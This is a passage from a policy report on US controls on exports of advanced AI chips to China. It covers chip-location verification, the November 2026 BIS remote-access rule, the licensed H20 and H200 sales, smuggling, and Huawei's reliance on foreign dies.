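With a random return request, a customer has to send back particular chips at short notice. The chance of exposing a customer who has diverted a share *q* of its chips is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

where *n* is the number of chips requested. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, which is the upper end of Epoch AI's assumption, requests for just five would have had a 90 percent chance of including at least one. An inspector who tested five randomly chosen machines would have the same chance, assuming one chip per machine. But somebody has to know which serial numbers to ask for. BIS's records show what exporters shipped over the years, and its general record-keeping rules don't require customers to keep inventories, so a reliable list of chips would improve almost every other method.

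Avellar and Grunewald consider remote video inspections and checks on customers' identities moderately effective. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and AI can now generate a false feed. Identity checks can uncover a hidden owner before a sale, but they don't track where the chips go afterwards. Tracing export documents is even less effective because documents can be forged.

The 5G system would put a radio inside the chip's package, so that its replies bypass the owner's computers and arrive after a more predictable delay. In simulations, nearly all round trips fell within a range of 2.6 milliseconds, compared with about 39 for ordinary 5G, which allows a much tighter limit on how far away the chip could be. Rajaraman and colleagues have tested the system only in simulation, with one device per radio cell. It would need new chips and a private 5G network at every approved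 site, and a chip would stop computing if it failed to renew its permission to run. The system goes well beyond the June text of the bill, which does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware or features that disable a chip.

Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that Nvidia's fleet-management service is optional, and that the owner can switch off or remove the program that reports on the chips. An honest customer could use the service to show that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler would not install it. The service would be more useful if sellers made it a condition of purchase and treated missing reports as a reason to investigate.

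CSIS proposes certifying distributors and tracking shipments, which would cover the period when chips are in transit and cannot respond to a server. Certifying the large distributors should be manageable because there are only a few, but they sell through many small resellers around the world, according to Avellar and Grunewald. A tracker attached to packaging would also be left behind if the chips were reboxed, and prosecutors say the Super Micro servers went to China in new, unmarked boxes.

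| Method | Cost | Readiness | Chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Relatively low; needs landmark servers | Demonstrated on H100s | Yes, for models with suitable security features, if owners cooperate |
| On-site inspections | High | In use | Yes, with a reliable inventory |
| Random return requests | Shipping and some lost use | New to export controls | Only if customers have agreed to them |
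| Remote video | Lower than a visit | Usable within about a year | Yes, if owners cooperate |
| Identity checks | Low per large order | In use | No |
| Nvidia's software | Probably low | Available, but optional | Yes, on supported chips if owners install it |
| 5G system | High; new chips and local networks | Simulation only | No |
| Certified distributors and tracked shipments | Moderate; falls on distributors and carriers | Needs a new certification scheme | No |

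The bill would do little about chips that are already abroad, because its duties apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. A chip that stays with its current owner in Malaysia would not be covered, even if its software could support location checks. This gap would matter less over time. If the total computing power ever exported doubled every year, older chips would make up a quarter of it two years after the rule took effect.

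### Security, trust and back doors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked about Foster's account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The claim of infeasibility is weak even without his account, because researchers have demonstrated signal-delay checks on Nvidia H100s (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026). Running such checks reliably across hundreds of thousands of chips is harder, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

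The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could compromise the systems that chips power. Any added software that answers outside messages gives attackers another target. The June text directs Commerce to prioritize security and confidentiality when it considers stronger mechanisms, and it also allows audits, which add no software to the chip. The risk also depends on the design, because a program that can only sign a number is much less dangerous than one that can change how the chip runs.

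Critics often conflate this risk with the fear of a back door, a hidden means of access to the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Beijing also objected when senators moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

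*The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that the act "explicitly forbids" such features. That overstates the June text, which says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch (which would disable a chip remotely) or geofencing (which would stop it working outside a set area). The text does not ban either. A signed reply to a publicly documented check is still very different from a secret back door, but Chinese buyers have some reason to worry about what Washington might require next. An outright ban on remote disabling would address that worry better than the present wording, without weakening the location checks.

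Customers elsewhere may share that worry. The industry association argues that hasty legislation "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Some companies disagree, including GeoComply, which signed a letter supporting the bill, but it works on location verification and has an obvious interest in a law requiring it. A better reply is that the checks could make chips easier to buy, because the June text asks Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A Malaysian company that can show its chips have not moved might accept a location check in return for a faster licence.

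Privacy is a stronger objection to the register than to the location checks. A signal that places a chip within 750 kilometres of Singapore reveals less than the delivery address the seller already has. But a US government list of every exported chip and its current user would reveal how much computing power each foreign company and government agency has. The June text directs Commerce to be flexible where other countries' privacy or data laws conflict with the rules. Commerce could go further by letting independent auditors hold the full list and pass on only the entries for chips that repeatedly fail their checks.

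## Rented chips abroad and the November 2026 rule

Location checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because those chips are where they are supposed to be. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies rent about 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power, over a third of China's total. Until November 2026, US export law did not limit how much they could rent.

### Why renting was lawful

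Export controls apply when goods, software or technology move across a border. A customer who rents a chip sends it data and instructions and gets results back, but the chip does not move. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also generally saw no export when foreign users could run a program on an American server but not download it.

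Under these opinions and the later chip controls, a Chinese company needed a licence from November 2023 to buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia. But if a Malaysian company bought the same chips, the Chinese company could rent all of them for years without a licence, which is not very different from owning them.

Renting was also better than buying from smugglers in most respects. It was legal, the machines came with Nvidia's support, and customers could use Blackwell chips that nobody could legally sell them in China. The main drawback was that the provider or the US government could end the arrangement.

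Alibaba was a customer of Megaspeed. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, have also used chips abroad. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to them, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese companies seldom disclose how much they rent, so estimates of the total are more useful than figures for any one company.

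BIS introduced its first, limited restriction on remote use in January 2026. Its conditions for H200 licences, published in the Federal Register, require the Chinese buyer to screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips over a network. These conditions did not affect chips in Southeast Asia.

### What the new rule requires

BIS issued a much broader rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which means it applies before the public has commented. BIS used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual consultation, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

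The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Commerce Department was under pressure over smuggling, and the rule came out as Trump left for a summit with Xi Jinping. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described the department as "scrambling" to show that it was cracking down.

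The rule controls the supply of chips to data centres that rent out computing power, but still does not treat the renting itself as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to any firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

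A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

That is 95 eight-chip servers, or about 300 of the newer B200s. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, 760 chips would cost around $26 million. They would have roughly half the computing power that BIS's 2022 definition requires of a supercomputer, and at 40 percent of their top speed they would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore allows a respectable research cluster, but not one that could train a frontier model at a competitive pace.

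Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing the chips among several buildings. The rule covers indirect access, so it still applies if a middleman rents 1,000 H100s and sublets them to a Chinese developer. Sellers also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content.

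The usual "knowledge" standard applies, and BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foundries to investigate who owns or controls their customers. If a data centre bought chips for local customers and later starts renting the equivalent of more than 760 H100s to a Chinese company, the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence, even if that owner or operator had no part in the original export.

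Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable". Operators have a reasonable defence for what they did before November, because BIS had said for years that its rules did not cover computing services.

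BIS will consider applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. It has also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large ones.

#### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the commerce secretary can add others. US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries do not need this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Stan says the reports are monthly.

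The exclusion does not apply to the remote-access restriction. An American cloud company can send any number of H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia for ordinary customers, but it needs a licence if it knows that more than 760 of them will serve a Chinese developer.

| Arrangement | Does the new rule require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian company imports H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
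| American cloud company sends H100s to its Malaysian data centre for local customers | No, if the exporter files the reports |
| The same data centre later rents 1,000 of those H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| Japanese data centre buys 500 H100s to rent to one Chinese developer | No, if it supplies no other computing power to Chinese companies |
| Japanese data centre buys 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese shop for product recommendations | No |
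| Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Texas | No |

The rule also gives chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements fewer ways to show a foundry that their product is not a restricted AI chip. It warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower standing in the US export control system, and that BIS could put the companies involved on the Entity List.

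### Can it work?

#### Finding the real customer

A provider knows from its billing how many chips each customer rents, but identifying the real customer can be much harder. A Thai industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) said that providers would have to find out who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the capacity and whether the customer passes access to another business.

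Even C4ADS could say only that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, and a Thai data centre with a small legal department is unlikely to find out more. The headquarters test also does not cover a company that really moves its head office from Beijing to Singapore while most of its engineers stay in China. BIS could also examine ownership and control, but a company with many small investors may have no single parent.

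Large customers should be easier to identify, because a new company that wants to rent 20,000 Blackwell chips needs a lot of money, and the company renting them out can ask where that money came from.

The exemption for recommender systems is another weakness, because a customer can use the same chips to recommend videos and, hours later, to train a language model. A company that rents out chips based on the customer's stated use may have no way to verify that use later. BIS could reduce the risk by capping the number of exempt chips for each recommender system according to its traffic.

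#### Staying below the threshold

Splitting up the 1 million H100e that China now rents would be impractical, because at 760 H100e per site it would take more than 1,300 data centres with no links between them that count under the rule. Even a cluster of 20,000 H100s would have to be split across 27 sites, and training one large model across them would need the sort of network that makes BIS count them together.

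Splitting the work across sites is more practical for inference (running a finished model), because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users while exchanging little data with the others. A Chinese company could therefore serve customers from many small sites, but it would pay more and have to deal with many landlords. Whether the sites were "linked" might then depend on technical details, such as whether one program assigned users to all of them.

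The rule's introduction is also unclear about whether different Chinese customers' chips count toward a single limit. It refers to both "companies" headquartered in China and "an entity". If BIS counted each customer separately, a site with 50 Chinese customers could supply each with 700 H100s, or 35,000 in all. If BIS counted their chips together, the limit for the whole site would be 760. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power as key issues for companies to raise in their comments. BIS should clarify soon whether it will count customers separately, because few operators can plan around limits that differ by a factor of almost 50.

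#### Processing the licences

Applications from the five countries could heavily burden an agency that has been losing staff. Malaysia imported $5.33 billion worth of GPUs in three months of 2025, according to TrendForce. If the average application covered $50 million worth of GPUs, that trade alone would produce over 100 applications a quarter, minus the share that went to American companies. Many would require an officer to trace foreign ownership, and applications from companies that already rent out chips will arrive at the same time.

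A backlog would mostly hurt Malaysian, Thai and Brazilian companies with no Chinese customers. It would not help Chinese developers, because exporters must wait for the licence. The greater danger to the controls is that officials under pressure to clear the queue may approve applications after checking only the paperwork.

#### Sales with no American seller

Suppose an Indonesian data centre buys used Nvidia servers from a Malaysian dealer and rents them to a Chinese company. No American is involved, but the United States still claims authority over the sale because the foreign direct product rule covers the chips and the new rule covers transfers by later owners. That claim is hard to enforce if neither the dealer nor the data centre has staff, property or bank accounts in the United States.

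Washington's main leverage is the supply of future chips. That should work on a cloud company that wants every new generation from Nvidia, but much less well on one that has already filled its building, has a five-year contract with one Chinese tenant and plans to close afterwards. The threats against tolerant governments seem intended for such cases, though enforcing a licence requirement at one data centre by imposing tariffs on Malaysia would be expensive.

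#### Data centres in the United States

The controls also have an odd gap inside the United States, where Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Moving a chip from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Texas isn't an export, so a rule that depends on one doesn't apply. American authorities could at least inspect such a site easily and seize the hardware if necessary.

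The Remote Access Security Act would address the problem more directly by amending the Export Control Reform Act to let the Commerce Department control remote use itself, rather than only shipments to the companies that make it possible. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending. The act would also strengthen BIS's position if a landlord cited the 2009 and 2014 opinions to challenge the new rule in court. BIS would still have to decide how much renting to allow and write the detailed restrictions.

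### The first effects

Suppliers reacted before BIS had time to decide many applications. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks have suspended loans for related projects, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

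Those sales could make smuggling more profitable. If landlords across Southeast Asia sell tens of thousands of used chips at once, prices there will fall, while Chinese buyers who have lost their rented machines will be willing to pay more. A sale within one of the five countries may itself need a licence, but the few investigators who would have to notice an unlicensed sale also have to look for smuggled servers.

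The country licences should make some smuggling easier to detect, though, because customs officers can now ask to see a licence for chips going to Malaysia or Singapore. Falsely declared servers will still get through unless someone opens the boxes, and some smugglers may switch to a country outside the five that require licences.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had exploited "for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says Chinese developers are "suddenly confronting a dire future", partly because American AI companies are trying to stop rivals from learning from their models' output.

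The Thai industry source was more worried about local business. Customer checks will cost money, and operators that have to turn away Chinese customers may be left with idle machines. Projects that depend on Chinese tenants could be delayed or changed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring chips into Thailand under the American exclusion, so some customers may move to them to be sure of getting the latest hardware. BIS understandably trusts companies that it can inspect and prosecute, but a Thai company with no Chinese customers has good reason to see the exclusion as protection for its American competitors.

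The rule could raise severity substantially. In the earlier illustration, with smuggling at Epoch's middle estimate and *D* at 5 million H100e, severity was 0.43. Removing all 1 million H100e of rented computing power would raise it to 0.63. If licences, evasion or a shift to smuggled and Chinese chips preserved half of that amount, severity would be 0.53. The result will depend heavily on BIS's decisions, because it reviews applications case by case and could approve nearly all or almost none.

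### Should renting be legal?

One argument for allowing Chinese customers to rent chips abroad is that rented chips are easier to control. A data center operator in Johor can disconnect a customer within minutes and knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long, whereas a chip in Shenzhen is beyond the reach of American law. The Chinese army would presumably hesitate to put secret work on a foreign company's machines, so renting is a poor way to meet the small military needs that a few smuggled servers can meet.

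Renting out chips abroad also benefits Nvidia. Part of the rent ends up with the company, and developers who use its chips keep writing software for them. If those developers can no longer rent, they have more reason to buy from Huawei. The Thai source expects Chinese cloud companies in Thailand to consider Chinese chips for this reason. How much business moves will depend on how many more chips China's factories can make.

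However, a developer that has finished training a model no longer needs the chips that trained it. It needs only the file of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, that file is a terabyte, and an ordinary gigabit connection can send it to China in a little over two hours. Disconnecting the customer the next day would prevent it from training a successor there but would not get the model back. Even a developer disconnected in the middle of a run would have saved copies and could continue training elsewhere. BIS justifies the rule largely on this basis, because it is concerned that advanced models could aid weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

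This objection seems decisive for large training runs. If the aim is to preserve a lead in frontier models, 50,000 chips in Malaysia are as useful to a Chinese developer as 50,000 in Shenzhen, apart from the risk of losing access to them. The objection is much weaker for inference. A company that runs a chatbot for Indonesian customers on rented chips loses that capacity as soon as the chips' owner cuts it off, so the power to disconnect has some value.

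Inference can also help to improve models, because developers use existing models to produce training data for new ones. Still, a company renting out chips can often roughly tell training from inference, because a big training run keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, while traffic on a public inference service rises and falls with demand. BIS could therefore license inference above the 760-chip threshold if the company limits how many chips a customer can link together, reports long periods of continuous use and keeps the right to disconnect the customer. BIS would need enough staff to read these reports.

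## The H20 and H200: chips sold under licence

Chinese companies can also legally buy some of Nvidia's data-centre chips and run them in China. The number they get depends on US export licences and the Chinese government's willingness to allow imports. Both governments have changed their policies since 2025, and their decisions have affected China's supply of computing power at least as much as many smuggling cases.

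### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 around the limits of the October 2023 rule. The chip does about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

296 × 8 ≈ 2,370

The weaker control category starts at a total processing performance of 2,400, which the H20 does not reach. The category's other test sets a minimum performance density of 3.2, and the H20, with a die of 814 square millimetres, has a density of 2.9.

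The H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's computing power, but its memory is faster, which makes it much better at inference than its TPP implies. To produce a word for a single user, a chip running a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so this takes about 17 milliseconds, compared with about 15 for an H200. The H200 is much faster when a chip serves many users at once or trains a model, because arithmetic then takes up most of the time. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, which is about right for training but misleading for some inference.

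Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when BIS began requiring a licence for them. Epoch AI converts this to about 220,000 H100e, which implies roughly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each.

Washington reversed its decision that July, but China then restricted imports. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. If the earlier $18 billion came in over about 15 months, sales had averaged $3.6 billion a quarter and so fell by almost 99 percent.

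### The terms of the H200 sales

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. Trump said the decision would "support American jobs" and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

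The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. The table uses the makers' published specifications, rounded.

| Chip | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Availability in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4,000 | US licence possible; Beijing discourages purchases |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 4,800 | US licence possible; Beijing limits purchases |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 8,000 | Barred by US controls |
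| Nvidia Rubin | 9 | 22,000 | Barred by US controls |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 3,200 | Sold by Huawei |

On these figures Huawei's chip comes close to the H200, but Tang and Tran write that the H200 generally has more mature software, works better in large clusters and does more work per watt. They add that the gap narrows on carefully tuned Chinese systems.

BIS set the conditions for H200 sales in January 2026. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. The exporter must also list the buyer's remote users in China and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. These tests can show that the chips are no more powerful than declared,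 but not where they will end up.

Tang and Tran report that some researchers estimate the 50 percent cap would allow just under 1 million H200s. The cap probably won't rise much, because it depends on American purchases of the same product, and American data centres are already replacing their H200s with newer chips.

The rule's geographic limits make less sense. It applies case-by-case review only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan, but an application to send one directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. So does an application to supply a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, even though American officials could inspect a site there much more easily than one in China.

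Routing the chips through the United States allows the government to collect its 25 percent charge. A White House proclamation of January 2026 imposed the charge as an import duty, presumably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Chips arrive from Taiwan, the importer pays the duty, the laboratory tests the shipment and the exporter sends it on to China under licence.

White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains how the duty singles out these sales. The duty covers chips in two narrow performance bands, one fitting the H200 and the other the MI325X. Importers do not pay it on chips for American data centres, research, repairs and various other domestic uses. The proclamation does not allow companies that re-export the chips to reclaim the duty, as they often can with other goods.

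### What Beijing let in

Around the time of Trump's May 2026 summit with Xi, Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Each could buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But Beijing required its main planning agency to approve every purchase. In mid-July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said deliveries had begun but were very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

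ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer, enough for a large training run but far fewer than the US allowed each company to buy.

Chinese regulators told buyers to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. Running them all would take around 900 megawatts before cooling, close to the output of a typical nuclear reactor. Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong cannot power them.

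Beijing is willing to let in some H200s. AsiaOne cites a July report in The Information that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and they wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference where possible. This policy lets Chinese developers use Nvidia chips for the hardest work while reserving a large market for domestic suppliers.

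The effect on severity can be large. The earlier illustration put severity at 0.43, with smuggling at Epoch AI's middle estimate and *D* at 5 million H100e. Adding H200s to that supply, and assuming that they replace nothing else, gives these results:

| H200s in use by Chinese companies | Severity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| 50,000 | 0.42 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 0.23 |

The 50,000 row is probably closest to what had reached the mainland by November, when several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. The 1 million row is roughly what Washington was prepared to allow. Beijing's restrictions account for almost all of the difference.

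Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At roughly the $23,000 per chip that Hsu paid in Operation Gatekeeper, that would be about 100,000 chips. Most of the Hong Kong stockpile therefore probably still belonged to Nvidia, which fits a report in August that it held about 500,000 H200s, most of them made for China. If customs valued the chips at their selling price, the duty on $2.4 billion would have been $600 million. Nvidia had forecast about $108 billion in revenue for the quarter, assuming no data-centre computing sales to China, so the licensed sales mattered little to its finances.

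On 17 November Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Huang's resignation the week before, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. The announcement came a day after the rule on remote access was published, and Caixin saw the halt as a sign of greater caution under the new management. Nvidia also had little commercial reason to send more chips, with 600,000 already waiting at the border.

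### Do licensed sales slow Huawei?

Huang has long argued that refusing to sell to China helps Nvidia's Chinese rivals. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has made a similar case. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, they write their software for them and find it hard to switch. Huawei then earns less and gets less help from users in improving its chips and software. Defenders of the controls reply that the sales give China computing power it cannot make itself.

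Both effects are possible, but more of one means less of the other. Suppose Chinese companies receive *N* licensed chips, and a share *s* of these take the place of equally powerful Chinese chips that the companies would otherwise have used. China's computing power then rises by

(1 − *s*) × *N*

while Chinese chipmakers lose *s* × *N* in sales. If *s* is 0.9, a million H200s add only 100,000 H100e and take a great deal of business from Huawei. If *s* is 0.1, they add 900,000 H100e and barely affect Huawei. The case for selling therefore needs a high *s*, and the case against needs a low one.

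The evidence suggests that *s* is low. The estimate of just under 1 million H200s is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, according to Tang and Tran. Even if the H200s had displaced all of those Chinese chips, *s* would have been less than 0.5. It was probably much lower, because computing power is so scarce in China that a Chinese chipmaker can find another buyer for almost any working chip. By the end of October, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Such prices suggest that Huawei's main problem is making enough chips, and licensed sales do not make that harder.

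Beijing's purchase rules could make licensed sales good for Huawei. Where regulators approve foreign chips only if the buyer also buys Chinese ones, in a ratio that Tang and Tran give as "70:30", selling more H200s also brings more orders for domestic suppliers.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of its RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). These are workstation cards, weak enough to comply with the export rules. Nvidia responded by calling the controls "outdated", according to the headline of Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026). The orders overstate what the companies need, since customers who expect to receive a fraction of an order tend to ask for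 more. One source told Reuters that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent, which would still be at least 150,000 cards.

But companies' preference for Nvidia gives Washington influence only if Beijing lets them act on it. Huang says that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips has fallen from 95 percent to practically zero, and he blames American restrictions. Those restrictions caused most of the early decline, but H20 sales collapsed after July 2025 even though Washington had permitted them. Tang and Tran conclude that H200 imports may be a stopgap for China until its own factories catch up, and that seems the better reading of Beijing's policy.

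The argument about software is stronger than the argument about sales. Beijing wants to use the H200 for training, where mature software and fast connections matter most, so China's best developers would keep writing their training code for Nvidia. Huawei's tools would then improve somewhat more slowly, even if Huawei sold every chip it made. This reliance on Nvidia would also let Washington threaten to cut off supply, but each threat gives Chinese companies another reason to prepare to do without Nvidia. They have already seen BIS restrict the H20 with little or no transition period and Nvidia halt H200 shipments without explanation.

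### Do legal sales replace smuggling?

A company that can buy a chip with a licence has little reason to pay a smuggler for one. The months when Washington blocked the H20 offer a rough test of whether smuggling rises when legal sales stop. The Financial Times traced more than $1 billion worth of AI chips that dealers sold in China between April and July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

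Over three months, that is nearly 15,000 H100e a month. Lawful H20 imports had averaged about the same, assuming they took 15 months, but cost more than three times as much per month. The black market matched the computing power of the lost H20 sales mainly because more than half of the smuggled chips were B200s, which are far more powerful than H20s.

This doesn't show that the ban caused the smuggling. Smugglers were already active before April, and no comparable count exists for the months before the ban. B200s were also just becoming available in large numbers, and buyers would have wanted them even if they could get H20s. Prosecutors date the start of the Super Micro scheme to 2023, so its $510 million of shipments in April and May 2025 can hardly have been a response to the H20 ban alone. Epoch AI writes that ending the ban seemed to reduce black-market demand, but that it is unclear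 whether demand recovered after Beijing stopped H20 imports. On balance, the episode suggests that some buyers turned to smuggled chips because they couldn't get H20s, but the scale is unknown.

The H200 could have been a better test because it is a closer substitute for what smugglers sell. If a server with eight H200s costs $300,000 before duty, the 25 percent tariff raises the price to $375,000, less than half of what dealers were asking in October. Any company allowed to buy at that price would do so, despite the tariff. But so few licensed chips have entered the mainland that they have hardly competed with the black market.

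The chips in Hong Kong may even supply it. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had moved through intermediaries and indirect routes. If the chips go to a company that Washington has licensed, the shipments may break only Chinese import rules, and American investigators would have no obvious reason to stop them. If the chips go to anyone else, it is ordinary diversion, from a stockpile just across the border from the most eager buyers.

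Large licensed sales would weaken the controls even if they replaced all smuggling. Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100e. If a million H200s arrived in a year and ended smuggling on that scale, Chinese users would still gain a net 520,000 H100e or so. A smaller quota, say 200,000, could in principle replace smuggled chips one for one, but many black-market buyers want Blackwells, which they cannot buy under licence.

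Legal sales also have the least effect on the buyers Washington is most worried about. BIS would presumably refuse a licence for a weapons laboratory, so the laboratory would still need a smuggler or a Chinese company willing to pass on some of its own chips. Tang and Tran point out that checking who uses a chip inside China is very difficult, since its owner can move it after delivery and shell companies can hide the new user. A few hundred H200s taken from a shipment of 10,000 would be enough for many military purposes, and an American inspector would have little chance of noticing.

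## Huawei: foreign-made dies and China's own factories

Chinese companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips can buy Huawei's Ascend processors, which account for about 80 percent of the computing power in Chinese-designed AI chips. Many of these processors contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Huawei used much of its stock of foreign parts in 2025 and will probably use up the rest in 2026. After that, its output will depend on Chinese factories and any foreign parts it can smuggle in.

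### What it takes to make an AI chip

China has capable chip designers, but they still draw their circuits with software from Western suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Factories use lithography machines to print the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the United States and the Netherlands have kept them out of China since 2019.

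SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and riskier. Its best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chip.

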